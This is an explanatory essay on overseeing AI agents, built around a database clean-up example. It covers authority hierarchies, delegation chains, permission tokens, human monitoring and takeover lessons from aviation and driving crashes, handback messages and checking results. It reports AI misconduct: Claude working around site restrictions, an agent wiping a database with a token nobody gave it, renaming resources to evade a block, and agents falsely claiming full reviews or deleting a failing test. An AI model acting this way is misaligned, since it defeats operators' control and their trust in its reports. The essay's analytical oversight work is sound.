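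OpenAI settles such conflicts through the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one when two conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide that links to the version of December 18, 2025, lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. "Developer" here means the deployer, and "user" usually means the operator. Neither the deployer nor the operator can override root or system rules, so the agent in the example should keep making backups.

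Many of OpenAI's own rules are only defaults, which have the lowest priority. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, it normally does, despite a default against abuse. Priority matters only when instructions conflict, and many that seem to conflict are compatible. If the deployer permits deletion without approval and the operator asks the agent to check first, the agent can satisfy both by checking.

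The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should trust Anthropic most, then deployers, then users, though this order is rough and has exceptions. A deployer can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn it against them. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere. For example, a deployer could stop the agent from deleting anything, but the agent should still tell the operator that it hasn't deleted the databases.

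Neither document gives much guidance on people who have no place in the order of authority. The colleague whose programs read a database every night has given the agent no instructions and has no level in that order. The agent has to consider the colleague's interests either as part of what the operator intends or because a higher-level rule requires it.

### Failing the task instead of breaking a rule

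An order of authority also doesn't settle whether a system should finish its task or respect a restriction that stands in the way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes several cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on what it could read. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

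A restriction on a page is evidence of what the page's owner wants. A person who opens a page that charges a fee understands that the owner expects payment, even if nobody has forbidden them to bypass the fee. An agent that considers only how to get the result may treat the fee as another technical problem.

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule, according to the trade publication THE Journal. If the database agent has switched off 40 databases and the remaining 20 need a password it doesn't have, it should leave them alone and report that the job is incomplete. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide the company's models from 2027.

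The rule will leave more jobs unfinished, some because of restrictions set by mistake. For deletions, this is usually worth it, since the operator can fix a wrong restriction in minutes. But it is often hard to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. When Claude Code blocks an action, it instructs the agent to find a safer path and not to route around the block. If the harness blocks the deletion of "temp2", switching "temp2" off and asking the operator is a safer path, while renaming it so that the restriction no longer applies is a workaround. A practical test is whether the person who set the restriction would object if they were watching.

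Microsoft's rule also applies only when there is already another rule to protect. No instruction against using the token appears in any of the accounts of the PocketOS case, so an agent could have obeyed every explicit prohibition and still deleted the database. The auto mode reviewer covers such cases better because it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

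The examples so far involve one operator instructing one agent, but agents increasingly split a job and give the parts to other agents. An operator might tell a coordinating agent to delete the old test databases and keep anything the finance team uses. The coordinator asks a second agent for a list of unused databases, then sends the list to a third with the instruction "delete these 60". That instruction is clear, but it omits the exception for finance, so the third agent cannot apply it. If the second agent mistakenly listed a database that finance opens once a year, the third will delete it.

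The risk of losing a limit on a task grows with each handover between agents. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving a given limit, the limit would survive three handovers 86% of the time and ten handovers 60% of the time, assuming that a lost limit never reappears. An operator can avoid much of this loss by having every agent receive the original instruction along with its part of the job.

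Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from research on human organizations to explain why agents further down a chain of delegation may not object. The first is the "zone of indifference". *How agents can delegate better* (Tomasev and Yadav, 2026) traces the term to a 1938 book by Chester Barnard, an American business executive, who used it for the range of requests an employee accepts without question. If a manager asks a sales representative to join a client meeting, for example, the representative simply goes. For an AI agent, the zone covers every request that its training and system instructions don't forbid. When the zone is wide, each agent passes along a slightly wrong request because it doesn't look forbidden.

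Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge the sender or ask a person to check, instead of simply complying, when a request is permissible but ambiguous in context. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent asked to delete 60 databases could at least ask why they are safe to delete. But if every agent in a long chain asks the operator, the operator gets back all the interruptions that delegation was supposed to remove. It would be better for most questions to go one step up the chain, and to reach the operator only if the coordinator can't answer them from the original instruction.

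The second idea, the authority gradient, comes from aviation, where a large difference in rank or experience can keep crew members from communicating properly. The senior person may overestimate what the junior one knows and give too vague an order, or the junior one may see a problem and stay quiet. Tomašev and colleagues expect both failures among AI agents. A capable coordinator may give a weaker agent a job that is too hard for it, and the weaker agent may accept because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them.

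Their advice is not entirely consistent. They recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, but objections from subordinate agents matter most in those tasks. The recommendation makes sense if "steeper" means that an agent needs more approval from above before it acts, but agents should remain just as willing to object.

Checks at the handover can catch some of these problems. In Claude Code, a secondary agent receives the coordinator's order where a user's request would normally be, so everything in it looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has a reviewer check the order before it goes out, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the user asked for and block it. When the secondary agent returns its results, the reviewer examines everything the agent did, in case text planted in a file or web page hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem at this stage, it only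 attaches a warning, and the coordinator still receives the results.

### Permissions that shrink, expire or end early

Tomasev and Yadav recommend that a coordinating agent give each of its helpers only the access that its part of the task requires. According to MarkTechPost's *Google DeepMind Proposes New Framework for Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the DeepMind proposal does this with "delegation capability tokens", each covering particular resources and operations. For example, the coordinator might hold a token for switching off and deleting databases on a test server, and give its search agent a read-only token. This is partly meant to prevent the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them.

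A permission can also have a time limit and the name of a responsible person. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity system for AI agents in which a signed record ties an agent's authority to a human for a fixed period. A shared registry lists records that are no longer valid. Applied to the databases, it could work like this:

1. The operator signs a permission for one agent to delete databases on the test server until Friday at five.
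2. The agent presents the permission with each deletion.
3. The server checks the signature, the scope and the time, and looks in the registry in case the operator has withdrawn the permission.
4. If any check fails, the server refuses.

The design is meant to stop an agent from exceeding its authority by using a permission it never received, spending more than its budget, or continuing after its time is up. Ramil and colleagues prove that the time limits hold under their cryptographic assumptions. The proof doesn't cover whether the operator should have granted the permission, so an agent with a valid signature could still delete a database that the finance team needs.

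Time limits mainly help with forgotten permissions, such as a token that somebody created for one job and left in a file. They do little against fast mistakes. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token valid for an hour would still have allowed it, and only a narrower scope or a confirmation step could have stopped it. Withdrawing a permission is even slower, because somebody first has to notice the problem. The withdrawal also has to apply to every agent in the chain. If the operator cancels the coordinator's permission but the third agent's token remains valid, the deletions continue.

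## Supervising the work and taking back control

An operator can stop an agent or withdraw its permissions only after noticing that something is wrong. This is hard when the machine nearly always works, and people who supervise such machines get little practice doing the work themselves. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both problems in automated plants and aircraft.

### Why a reliable machine is hard to watch

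Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge found this ironic, because designers often automate to remove an unreliable human and then rely on that human at the most difficult moments.

She objected to monitoring partly because of the limits of attention. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some plants make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

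Speed also makes supervision difficult. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. If the database agent makes 460 tool calls in an hour, or about one every eight seconds, an operator could read the commands as they scroll past but could hardly work out each time whether the evidence justified the agent's conclusion.

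Complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, usually because the system rarely fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed research on complacency in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. Researchers have found complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants. People are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rarer, so making a system more reliable can make its supervisor worse at detecting the failures that remain.

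Complacency can be a natural response to experience, although the word implies blame. With each job in which operators find no mistakes, they learn to see watching as a waste of time. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tool calls. The chance that a job of 460 calls contains no such mistake is 0.999^460, or about 63%, so an operator who watches every call will usually find none. If a better model makes one serious mistake in 10,000 calls, the operator will find none in more than 95% of jobs.

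Reminding operators to pay attention would solve only part of the problem. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions, and then let the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and awareness depended a good deal on how much control people had kept. They concluded that the most likely cause of the lower awareness was the shift from active to passive processing of information. A person who follows a decision, even attentively, may understand the situation less well than one who has to make it. For the databases, this suggests having the operator decide some of the doubtful cases instead of only reading the agent's decisions.

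Automation can also hide a developing fault. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated with the rudder. The pilot didn't know about the engine until the autopilot failed too, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the pilot recovered it. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of camouflage and argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously". AI agents often don't fail obviously. If the database agent can't read the log that shows when somebody last used a database, it may use the creation date instead, and its list of unused databases will still look complete.

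### Asiana 214 and the automatic throttle

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The aircraft had an autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to keep the speed the pilots have selected. The NTSB's account, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, gives this sequence:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying it chose an autopilot mode to descend faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, it started to climb instead.
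2. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
3. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.
4. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed of 137 knots and only slightly too high. But the engines were still at idle, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing at this point.
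5. The speed kept falling. The crew realized at about 200 feet that the aircraft was too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until it was below 100 feet, which was too late.

The NTSB's slides on the accident, *Operational Factors*, add that the pilot who chose the new autopilot mode did not call it out to the others.

The autothrottle worked as its designers intended. Cox, who investigated the crew's actions for the NTSB, reports in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots expected it to engage by itself and maintain the approach speed. The 777 has a feature that does this when the speed drops too low, but it doesn't work in HOLD. Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, and the training slides left it out. The simulator exercise showed the feature working but never showed HOLD preventing it. Many other 777 pilots whom investigators interviewed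 didn't know about the exception either.

However, an instructor who had encountered the exception several times had taught it to his students, including the pilot who was flying that day. Hearing about an exception once in training evidently does little to protect a pilot who encounters it months later in a busy cockpit.

The misunderstanding also doesn't explain why nobody responded sooner to the low speed. The weather was clear and the instruments showed the speed, but a pilot didn't push the throttles forward until 28 seconds after it fell below 137 knots. Cox points to the airline's policy of using as much automation as possible, which had led the pilots to rely on it. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, workload and poor supervision of the pilot who was flying, so automation was only part of the cause.

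Supervisors will never know every exception in a complicated machine. They can protect themselves by watching the result they care about as well as the machine's settings, and by deciding beforehand when they will step in. For the test server, the result might be the number of nightly reports that fail. An operator who has decided to stop the agent at the first failed report can do so without knowing why the agent's check of recent use missed a database.

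### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under automatic control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's investigation allows a close comparison of what the car and its operator were doing.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
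| 5.6 | The software detected the pedestrian but did not recognize her as one |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking could have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The software determined that a collision was imminent, and held back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
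| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid violent braking after false alarms and to give the operator a chance to take control. But the software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, so an operator could no longer have stopped it in time. The operator had to notice the danger before the software did, which required watching the road the whole time.

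The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 uninterrupted seconds when the car passed the same stretch of road earlier that evening. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. She could have been both complacent and knowingly breaking a rule, since Uber banned phones at the wheel and fired people for using them. She had already completed the route 73 times in automatic mode, enough to learn that usually nothing happens. Uber rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras that faced its operators, yet it caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy within about ten months.

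Uber had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its braking would have avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second operator and the Volvo's braking, and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

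A company that relies on someone to watch an AI agent could likewise plant errors, such as the busy database on the list of 60, to check whether anyone is watching. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a machine's failure rate makes operators distrust it, so the company should tell them soon after each planted error that it was a test.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers have measured takeovers most thoroughly in cars, nearly always in simulators. The car signals the driver to take over, or a danger appears, and the researchers time the driver's response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 520 average or median times. These times had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van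 Lint, 2025).

The longest time comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it reflects how long they chose to take more than how long they needed. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same tendency with much shorter warnings.

| Time available | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
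| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers took over more slowly when the situation was less urgent, when they were holding a device, when they were doing something that occupied their eyes, or when they hadn't yet been through a takeover in the experiment. They were also slower when the request was only visual, or when there was none, than when it came as a sound or a vibration. Age had no consistent effect. Heavy traffic can also slow takeovers. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. An operator who reads email while an agent works has several of these disadvantages, especially if the agent's request for help is a silent message in another window.

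The average time people need to take back control is a poor guide to how much warning to give, because a few people take much longer than the rest. In one study, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, about four in ten would miss a deadline set at the average, and one in 20 would need almost eight seconds. Liang and colleagues propose predicting how long a driver will need in the situation and adding a buffer. More warning helps only up to a point, since drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

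Takeover times have been shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so ordinary drivers would likely take longer.

Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do either without having seen the car behind. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show how safe a takeover is, because mental load and understanding of the situation also affect how well drivers respond.

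Understanding what a process is doing can take far longer than reacting to it. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and can act only on minimal information. The Asiana crew had 28 seconds, about ten times the average takeover time for drivers, but unlike a driver in a simulator, they received no request to take over.

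Taking over from a software agent is more like taking over an industrial plant than a car, because the operator can stop the agent in a second but may need half an hour to find out which of 60 databases are gone and whose programs depended on them. Unlike an aircraft, an agent can often wait while the operator catches up. When damage happens too fast for anyone to step in, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, or not building the process at all if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure would be too severe. The deletion at PocketOS was that fast, so the protection had to be in place before the agent acted.

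### How many machines one person can supervise

People who supervise slow machines usually look after several at once, so their attention becomes the scarce resource. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a number called fan-out:

fan-out = (unattended running time ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 12 minutes before it needs the operator, and each intervention takes 3 minutes. While one agent runs, the operator can attend to 12 ÷ 3 = 4 others. Including the first agent, the fan-out is 5.

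Now suppose that each intervention also involves a minute of waiting while the operator works out what the agent was doing. Each intervention then effectively takes 4 minutes, and the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4, one fewer agent than before. A clear summary at the start of each request could bring it back to 5.

The formula gives an upper limit, since an operator at full fan-out has no time for anything else. With five agents, five interventions of 3 minutes fill the whole 15-minute cycle. The agents would also have to need attention one at a time, but in practice their needs overlap. If each of the five needs attention 20% of the time, independently of the others, then whenever one needs it, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8^4) that at least one other does too. Some agents then have to wait, and the operator may rush. With three agents, the operator would be busy for 9 of every 15 minutes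 and could look at the logs in between.

Fan-out has a more serious weakness for AI agents, because it counts only the interventions that happen. An agent that guesses instead of asking can run unattended for hours, which gives it a high fan-out. By this formula, one person could supervise many copies of DeepSeek-v4, which hardly ever asked questions in UnderSpecBench but committed the most violations. The running time in the formula should therefore measure how long an operator can safely leave an agent alone, which depends on how often it goes wrong and how quickly the damage grows.

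### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses data from millions of interactions with AI agents. Part of the study examines how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
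|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves all actions automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this to mean that people who stop using approval prompts still supervise the agent, but with a different strategy. New users approve each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

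This is plausible, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop monitoring the work. But other explanations fit the same numbers, and Anthropic mentions several of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people found the setting.

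The users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The experience figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the tool would have quit long before reaching that many. The difference between new and experienced users may therefore partly reflect who kept using the tool rather than what they learned.

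Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead because automatic approval may make turns longer. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of one-minute turns, while an experienced user interrupts 9% of two-minute turns. The experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns but interrupts less often per minute of work. These durations are hypothetical, but the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't necessarily mean that experienced users monitor more closely.

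The two trends could come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything and rarely check the work, while others follow it closely and interrupt often. The group's averages would still rise on both measures. Anthropic could test this by comparing interruption rates in sessions with and without automatic approval, for the same users and similar tasks.

The most common reason users interrupted the agent was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had already received enough help, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step themselves. Only some interruptions prevent a mistake, and the study doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

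Anthropic uses these results to argue against requiring a person to approve every action, and says the aim should be for people to be able to intervene when it matters. That aim is reasonable, and a rule that only produces unread approvals would not achieve it. But Anthropic describes a move towards monitoring, which Bainbridge and the NTSB both found people do badly. Coding is also a favorable case, as Anthropic acknowledges, because programmers can test and compare the results before releasing them. Someone who supervises deletions on a live server has less chance to catch a mistake later.

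Longer tasks are also harder to supervise. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, and people can only keep watching something uneventful for about half an hour. For long jobs, the operator could set checkpoints instead of relying on attention, such as having the agent pause after every ten databases. The harness could also sound an alarm when a nightly report fails or the agent tries to switch off a database that somebody used this week.

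### Losing the skill to take over

Even an operator who notices a problem in time may no longer know how to deal with it. Bainbridge describes how experienced plant operators change a process with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to keep correcting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner. The loss of skill matters most when the operator has to take over, because something has probably gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

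Operators' knowledge also fades or never develops. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Some operators apparently cared about keeping their skills. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

A 2025 colonoscopy study led by Budzyń suggests that skill can decline quickly. Four Polish centers had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

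The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Doctors may also have grown used to the AI's help and paid less attention when it was off, which would be a change of habit more than a loss of ability. The distinction hardly matters to a patient whose adenoma is missed, but it matters to a hospital because a reminder may be enough to change a habit, while doctors need practice to regain a lost skill.

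Tomašev and colleagues propose that systems for delegating work should sometimes give people tasks that a machine would otherwise do, accepting a little inefficiency to maintain their skills. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. After the Asiana accident, the NTSB recommended that the airline have its pilots fly manually more often, in training and on normal flights.

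Practice need not take much time. In the earlier calculation, delegating the clean-up saved 67 minutes, leaving aside errors that nobody noticed, so doing every tenth clean-up by hand would add an average of about seven minutes per clean-up. The operator should practice investigating who uses a database, which needs judgment, rather than typing deletion commands.

A quicker option is for the operator to judge five databases before looking at the agent's verdicts, then compare. This keeps the operator thinking actively, which Endsley and Kiris's result suggests is important, and shows how often the operator and agent disagree. It prepares the operator less well for a day when the agent isn't available. It is unclear how much practice is enough, and the amount probably differs between a manual skill, like flying, and knowledge of a company's databases, which also goes out of date.

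Skill loss could become a large problem with AI agents because people use them so much. In a later study, Anthropic put the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. Such users get a lot of practice directing an agent but may get very little doing the work themselves. Bainbridge observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

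### What a handback must tell the operator

A handback is when the machine returns control to the operator, either because it can't continue or because the operator has stopped it. The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes to catch up before taking over. An agent's operator has usually been doing something else and doesn't have that time, so the agent's message has to give as much as it can of the information the operator would have gained by catching up.

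Suppose the database agent stops partway through a list of 60 because the server rejects its password. The message "I ran into a problem and couldn't finish" would be true but almost useless to the operator. The accidents and Bainbridge's account of plants suggest what a better message would contain.

| The operator needs to know | In the message about the databases |
|---|---|
| Why the work stopped and how urgent it is | The server rejected the password at 14:10. Nothing will be lost before Friday. |
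| What is still running | A timer will permanently delete 12 databases on Friday unless somebody cancels it. |
| What has changed, and what is half done | 40 databases are off, including those 12. "orders_2021" is off, but its nightly backup is still running. The other 19 are unchanged. |
| What can still be undone, and until when | The operator can switch all 41 back on, but the 12 only until Friday. |
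| What the agent doesn't know or had to assume | "temp2" has no usage log, so the agent went by its creation date. |
| Which decision comes next, and what happens without one | Does anyone still need "temp2"? If nobody answers, it stays off and the agent won't delete it. |

A status summary should list what is still running near the top, because people easily get this wrong. The Asiana pilots believed the autothrottle was controlling their speed when it had stopped. An operator who stops an agent can make the opposite mistake, believing that everything has stopped while a timer or a second agent keeps deleting.

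The harness should take the facts from the server and the log of commands, not from the model's account of its work, which may be wrong or incomplete after a long job. "40 databases are off" should mean that a program has just checked all 40. The model can still explain why it chose them, as long as the operator can distinguish the explanation from the checked facts.

Stopping can cause damage. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, but some processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to be stabilized instead. An agent that stops while moving a database may leave half the data in each place. A good stop button would therefore let the agent finish or undo its current step, then halt everything else, including timers and any agents working under it. The operator also needs a way to stop the agent immediately if the current step is the mistake.

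The operator and the agent must also both know who is in charge. Bainbridge points out that a person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Once control passes back to the operator, the harness should stop the agent from making changes until the operator explicitly returns the job. By then the operator may have switched some databases back on by hand, so the agent should inspect the server again before continuing with its old list.

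## Checking the result and deciding who answers for it

Once the agent has finished, the operator still has to find out what it did and whether that was right. The most direct way is to compare the server before and after the job, using a program that the agent can't change:

1. Before the job, save a list of every database the agent can reach, with its size, owner and backups. Save the server's settings too.
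2. Write down which differences the job should produce. If the operator approved 60 deletions, those 60 databases should disappear and nothing else should change.
3. After the job, make the same list again and compare the two.
4. Find the cause of every unexpected difference, and of every expected one that is missing.

Suppose the comparison shows that 58 of the 60 databases are gone, along with one that nobody approved for deletion, and that the server now keeps backups for 7 days instead of 30. An operator who checked only the goal would see the lower storage bill and be satisfied, although the bill fell partly because of the two mistakes. The check therefore has to cover the limits as well as the goal.

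The comparison can't show whether the 60 databases belonged on the list. The operator can check some by hand while they are only switched off. If three of the 60 are still in use, a random sample of ten has a 43% chance of including at least one of the three, and a sample of 20 has a 71% chance. A small random sample can easily miss rare mistakes, so the operator should start with the databases that would be worst to lose.

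Some actions also leave no trace on the server. The two lists would still match if the agent sent customer records to an outside service, or if it skipped half the databases it was supposed to read. To detect either problem, the operator needs the harness's log of what the agent did.

### Why the agent's own report is not enough

Reading the agent's closing message is much quicker than reading its log, but the message may describe work that the agent never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could process all the files for a job at once. They instructed the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

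A program then searched the logs for at least one line from each file. This test is lenient because an agent could pass it without reading any file to the end. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another AI model sorted the reports from these incomplete runs into three kinds. The table shows results for four of the models and the total for all twelve.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete: admitted it | Incomplete: didn't mention it | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
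|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention what it had left unreviewed, which can mislead a reader just as much. Counting both false claims and omissions, 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, which amounts to 55% of all runs. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to split the work among helpers, the agents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

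The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. They missed defects because they skipped files, but the false claim gives the operator a reason not to check the skipped files.

Serious cases seem to be much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The 1.8% and the 55% measure different things, because Zhang counted only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences, while Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap in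 a job that required reading many files. An operator who asks an agent to check 60 databases for customer records is closer to the situation Smyth and colleagues studied, and should have a program count how many databases the agent opened.

### What users complain about

False reports are one of 23 kinds of failure that Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for users' accounts of an agent handling a task differently from what they expected. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable enough, such as when it couldn't solve a coding problem.

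The researchers first sorted 120 posts into categories by hand, then used a language model to look for missing categories in larger samples, which added six. A model then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. In a check against human labels, about 95% of the categories it assigned were correct, but it missed about a third of the cases people had found.

| Group | Share of failures | Largest category in the group | With the test databases |
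|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) | The agent retries a rejected password all night |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) | It deletes a database the operator told it to keep |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) | It reports backups that don't exist |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%) | It also tidies up another server |
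| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%) | It calls "temp2" unused without any evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | – | It puts customer names in a public log |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | – | It moves data to another account so that this bill falls |

Departures from the expected course of the work, such as abandoning an approved plan, made up another 11.5% and were the third-largest category overall. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that took a consequential step without asking (4.2%) as about agents that asked unnecessarily (1.2%).

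These percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often tasks fail. Nobody knows how many tasks the users delegated, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a routine success. The shares also add up to 100%, so one can rise simply because another falls. Over the 18 months, the share for instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share for stopping and resources rose. Agents may have become better at following instructions while getting stuck no more often than before.

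Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 failure categories and, for each category, reported whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated how serious and how easy to notice it was. This gave 365 ratings, 14 to 17 per category. The results were unrelated to each category's share of the failures on Reddit. For example, 13 of 16 people had used an agent that flattered them or apologized too much, but this behavior made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit.

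The survey doesn't measure failures per task either, because respondents were asked only whether a failure had ever happened. Someone who has delegated 1,000 tasks has an 86% chance of having seen a failure that occurs once in 500 tasks. The survey also misses failures that nobody noticed. Only one of 14 people reported that an agent had exposed private information, but an agent can do that without the user finding out.

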